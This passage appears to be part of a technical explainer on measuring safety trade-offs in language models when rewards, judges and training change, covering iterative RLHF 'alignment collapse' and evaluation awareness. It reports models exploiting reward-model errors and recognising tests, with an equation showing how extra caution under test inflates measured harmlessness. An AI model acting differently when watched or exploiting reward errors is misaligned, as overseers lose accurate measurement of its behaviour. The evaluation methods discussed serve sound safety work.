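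*APEX* changes the training signal continuously. It gives a reward more weight when the model is learning strongly from that reward, when the reward conflicts little with the others, and when it is far from its best known level. The paper proves that no weight can be more than about 7.4 times another, but its limit on how fast the weights can change is much weaker. It allows a total change of 1.73 in one step, and no two sets of weights can differ by more than 2. Two checkpoints from such a run may have been trained towards quite different goals, so the path between them reflects both the model's learning and the change of goal.

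The trade-off can also become steeper during training. The variance of APEX's combined learning signal fell from about 0.40 to 0.28, which the paper attributes to increasing conflict between rewards. If that is right, early checkpoints make it look too easy to improve all the objectives at once.

The reward for the same answer can change during training even if nobody changes the reward formula. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reward a model for being confident in its own answers, because they found that models are usually more confident when they refuse harmful requests than when they comply. As training makes the model more confident in refusing, the same refusal earns a higher reward, so a rising reward curve partly reflects higher scores for the same responses.

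Iterative RLHF creates a stronger feedback loop. After each round, people or a judge model compare the policy's latest answers, and the developer retrains the reward model on those comparisons to correct the errors that the policy has learned to exploit. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) explains how the loop can reinforce those errors instead.

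The standard policy maximises the current reward and ignores the fact that its answers will shape the next reward model. If it took this into account, it would maximise:

current reward + effect of the answer on future rewards

In a simplified version, the second term is the negative of the reward model's error on the answer, multiplied by how strongly the answer affects the reward model's parameters. This term penalizes overrated answers and gives underrated ones a bonus. Without it, the policy keeps producing overrated answers, which make up a growing share of the reward model's training data. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse.

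They showed this in a simulation where they knew the true value of every action. The standard policy first moved towards the best action and then drifted away from it, while the corrected policy reached it and stayed there. The reward model trained on the latest 50 samples and received five new ones per round, so its data covered only the previous ten rounds. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values.

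The evidence from language models is more limited. After 500 rounds of training with Llama-3.2-1B, a judge preferred the corrected model's answers on 440 questions and the standard model's on 256, with 121 ties. This shows that the correction helped, but not that the standard model collapsed. The correction also relied on a preference model as a stand-in for the truth. A practical version, which estimates the reward model's errors from the reward model's recent changes, won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties (one-sided p = 0.029, or about 0.057 two-sided).

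The main danger in drawing a front is using the training reward as an axis. If each round's reward model scores that round's checkpoint, the scores are on different scales, and during a collapse the front could move outwards while the answers got worse. Scoring every checkpoint with one judge that was not used in training keeps the scale fixed, although that judge can still be biased.

### When the test changes

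The most visible change is replacing the judge, which would have moved the average score by 6.6 points in Larsen's study of refusals. But scores can change even when the recorded settings are the same. Latif and colleagues evaluated the same saved models twice, always choosing the most probable token. A GRPO-trained model's rate of unsafe answers was 3.0 percentage points higher than the original model's in one evaluation and 5.5 points lower in the other. They therefore based their main results on eight sampled answers per prompt.

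Changes in a model can change what a fixed test measures. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave no recorded final answer to 36% of the AILuminate prompts. Its unsafe rate is 18.3% among the answers it gave, or 11.7% if every missing answer counts as safe. How a developer counts missing answers hardly matters for a model that nearly always answers, so they might not notice the effect until a later version starts leaving answers unfinished.

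Product settings can also change a model's safety, even when its weights stay the same. When Latif and colleagues switched on thinking mode in four Qwen3 models, the share of unsafe final answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. A front measured with thinking off may therefore not describe a service that later switches it on.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

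Recognising a test isn't the same as behaving differently in it, but a simple equation shows how much it could matter:

measured harmlessness = harmlessness in use + share of prompts recognised as tests × extra caution in tests

Suppose a model scores ten points higher on harmlessness when it recognises a test. If its recognition rate rose from 72% to 80%, its measured harmlessness would rise by 0.8 points, almost the whole gap between models B and C, without the model being any safer in use. Checking its answers for stated suspicion wouldn't solve this, because Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor.

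### Remedies for changing models

The safest way to handle dependent checkpoints is to treat each whole run as one observation. Each run then contributes one front, as in the attainment function. This works however the checkpoints within a run depend on each other and however fast the model changes during training.

Treating training runs as repeats assumes that the recipe and the test stay the same. If a developer does three runs in March, changes the data filter, and does three more in September, the six runs are not repeats of one recipe. When comparing two methods, the developer can alternate between them so that slow changes affect both about equally. Alternating won't help much if a sudden change falls between the two runs of a pair.

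The developer can see regressions by drawing current fronts at steps chosen in advance. For example, a method that trains one model per weight would give one front from all its models at step 2,000 and another at step 4,000. Unlike the best-so-far front, the current front can shrink between those steps.

This assumes all the runs learn at about the same speed. Suppose helpfulness rises by one point every 100 steps. At step 1,000, a run that is 200 steps behind will score two points lower, a gap as large as the evaluation error with 400 prompts. The assumption would not hold for the REINFORCE runs by Lu and colleagues.

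Two runs at the same step number can also have had different amounts of training. Latif and colleagues compared several ways of making VibeThinker-3B safer, all at iteration 150. One method, ESPG, tries random changes to the weights, moves towards those that score well, and limits the drift from the original model. It was the most successful, cutting the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, while GRPO cut it only to 15.2%. But ESPG generated 90,000 answers during training and GRPO only 19,200, so the researchers don't attribute the difference to the algorithm. Matching runs by compute or number of generated answers is often fairer than matching them by step.

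If there is only one run, block resampling can give a rough error for its average on a plateau. The developer draws groups of neighbouring checkpoints instead of single ones, which preserves the dependence within each group. This requires fluctuations that fade within the length of a block, and no lasting trend across the run. For an autoregressive series with a correlation of 0.8, the estimated standard errors are still too small:

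| Checkpoints | Block length | Estimated standard error as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 30% |
| 20 | 5 | 52% |
| 20 | 10 | 52% |
| 200 | 20 | 84% |

With twenty checkpoints, short blocks break up too much of the dependence and long blocks leave too few blocks to compare. The 200 checkpoints in the last row would have to come from a plateau ten times as long, because saving that many from the original stretch would only make neighbouring checkpoints more alike. Block resampling also doesn't measure how results vary across seeds, so it can't replace repeated runs.

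### Remedies for changing tests

When a developer switches to a new judge, it can use that judge to regrade the answers of a fixed set of older models, called anchors. Suppose the old judge gave five anchors an average harmlessness of 0.80 and the new judge gives the same answers 0.74. A new model that scores 0.77 with the new judge would then score about 0.83 on the old scale.

This correction assumes that the new judge is stricter by the same amount for every model. If the difference between the judges varies across models with a standard deviation of 0.02, five anchors leave an error of about 0.022 in the adjusted score. Even unlimited anchors would leave an error of 0.020, because the new model's own difference from the average is unknown. A developer who has saved all the old answers would do better to regrade them with the new judge.

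Anchors also require the judge to stay stable between re-scorings. If it drifts by half a point a month and the team re-scores every six months, scores can be three points off before anyone checks. Re-scoring can also miss small shifts. If the judge changes its grade on 10% of answers, the team would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an average shift of 4.4 points by re-grading 400 saved answers, or 2.6 points by re-grading 1,200.

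Re-scoring old answers can't reveal that a new model recognises tests or that prompts have leaked into training data, because the anchors' behaviour hasn't changed. To check for a suspected leak, the developer can test the new model and the anchors on both the old prompts and a new private set. If the new model's lead is much smaller on the private set, the old prompts are probably too familiar to it.

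A time-varying Gaussian process deals with gradual change by giving old measurements less influence. It multiplies the usual covariance between two recipes by a factor that shrinks as the time between their measurements grows. Take one recipe with an exact past measurement and a prior standard deviation of 0.10. The table shows the uncertainty about its score today:

| Age of the measurement | No drift | Correlation of 0.99 per month | Correlation of 0.90 per month |
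|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0.034 | 0.085 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0.046 | 0.096 |

An ordinary Gaussian process would treat the year-old score as if it were new. With fast drift, the same score is almost worthless.

To estimate the speed of drift, the developer has to measure the same recipe or anchor on several dates. The usual time-varying model assumes that scores change at a steady typical rate. A new judge causes a sudden jump, which the model would spread over the months before and after it. It is better to correct for known jumps first and use the model for the remaining changes. Training steps also need their own time axis, because checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 4,000 may differ greatly even if the developer tested both on the same day.

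Dynamic multi-objective optimisation searches for a front that changes over time. A typical algorithm regularly re-tests a few stored solutions. If their scores have changed, it re-tests all its stored solutions, replaces the old scores, and adds new solutions to search for the new front. The laser researchers used a simple form of this when they remeasured their stored pulses every ten rounds. Some algorithms also predict the next front from its past positions, which works only if the front moves in a regular way.

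These algorithms need the front to stay unchanged long enough to run a new search. Their standard test problems often allow a thousand or more evaluations between changes. A developer can practically re-test a thousand stored checkpoints, but not train a thousand new models every time the data or the reward changes. For language models, re-testing is therefore more useful than the search. It can show that an old front is out of date and which stored models are still good. Finding new trade-offs would take more training runs, and the training signal or the test may change again before they finish.
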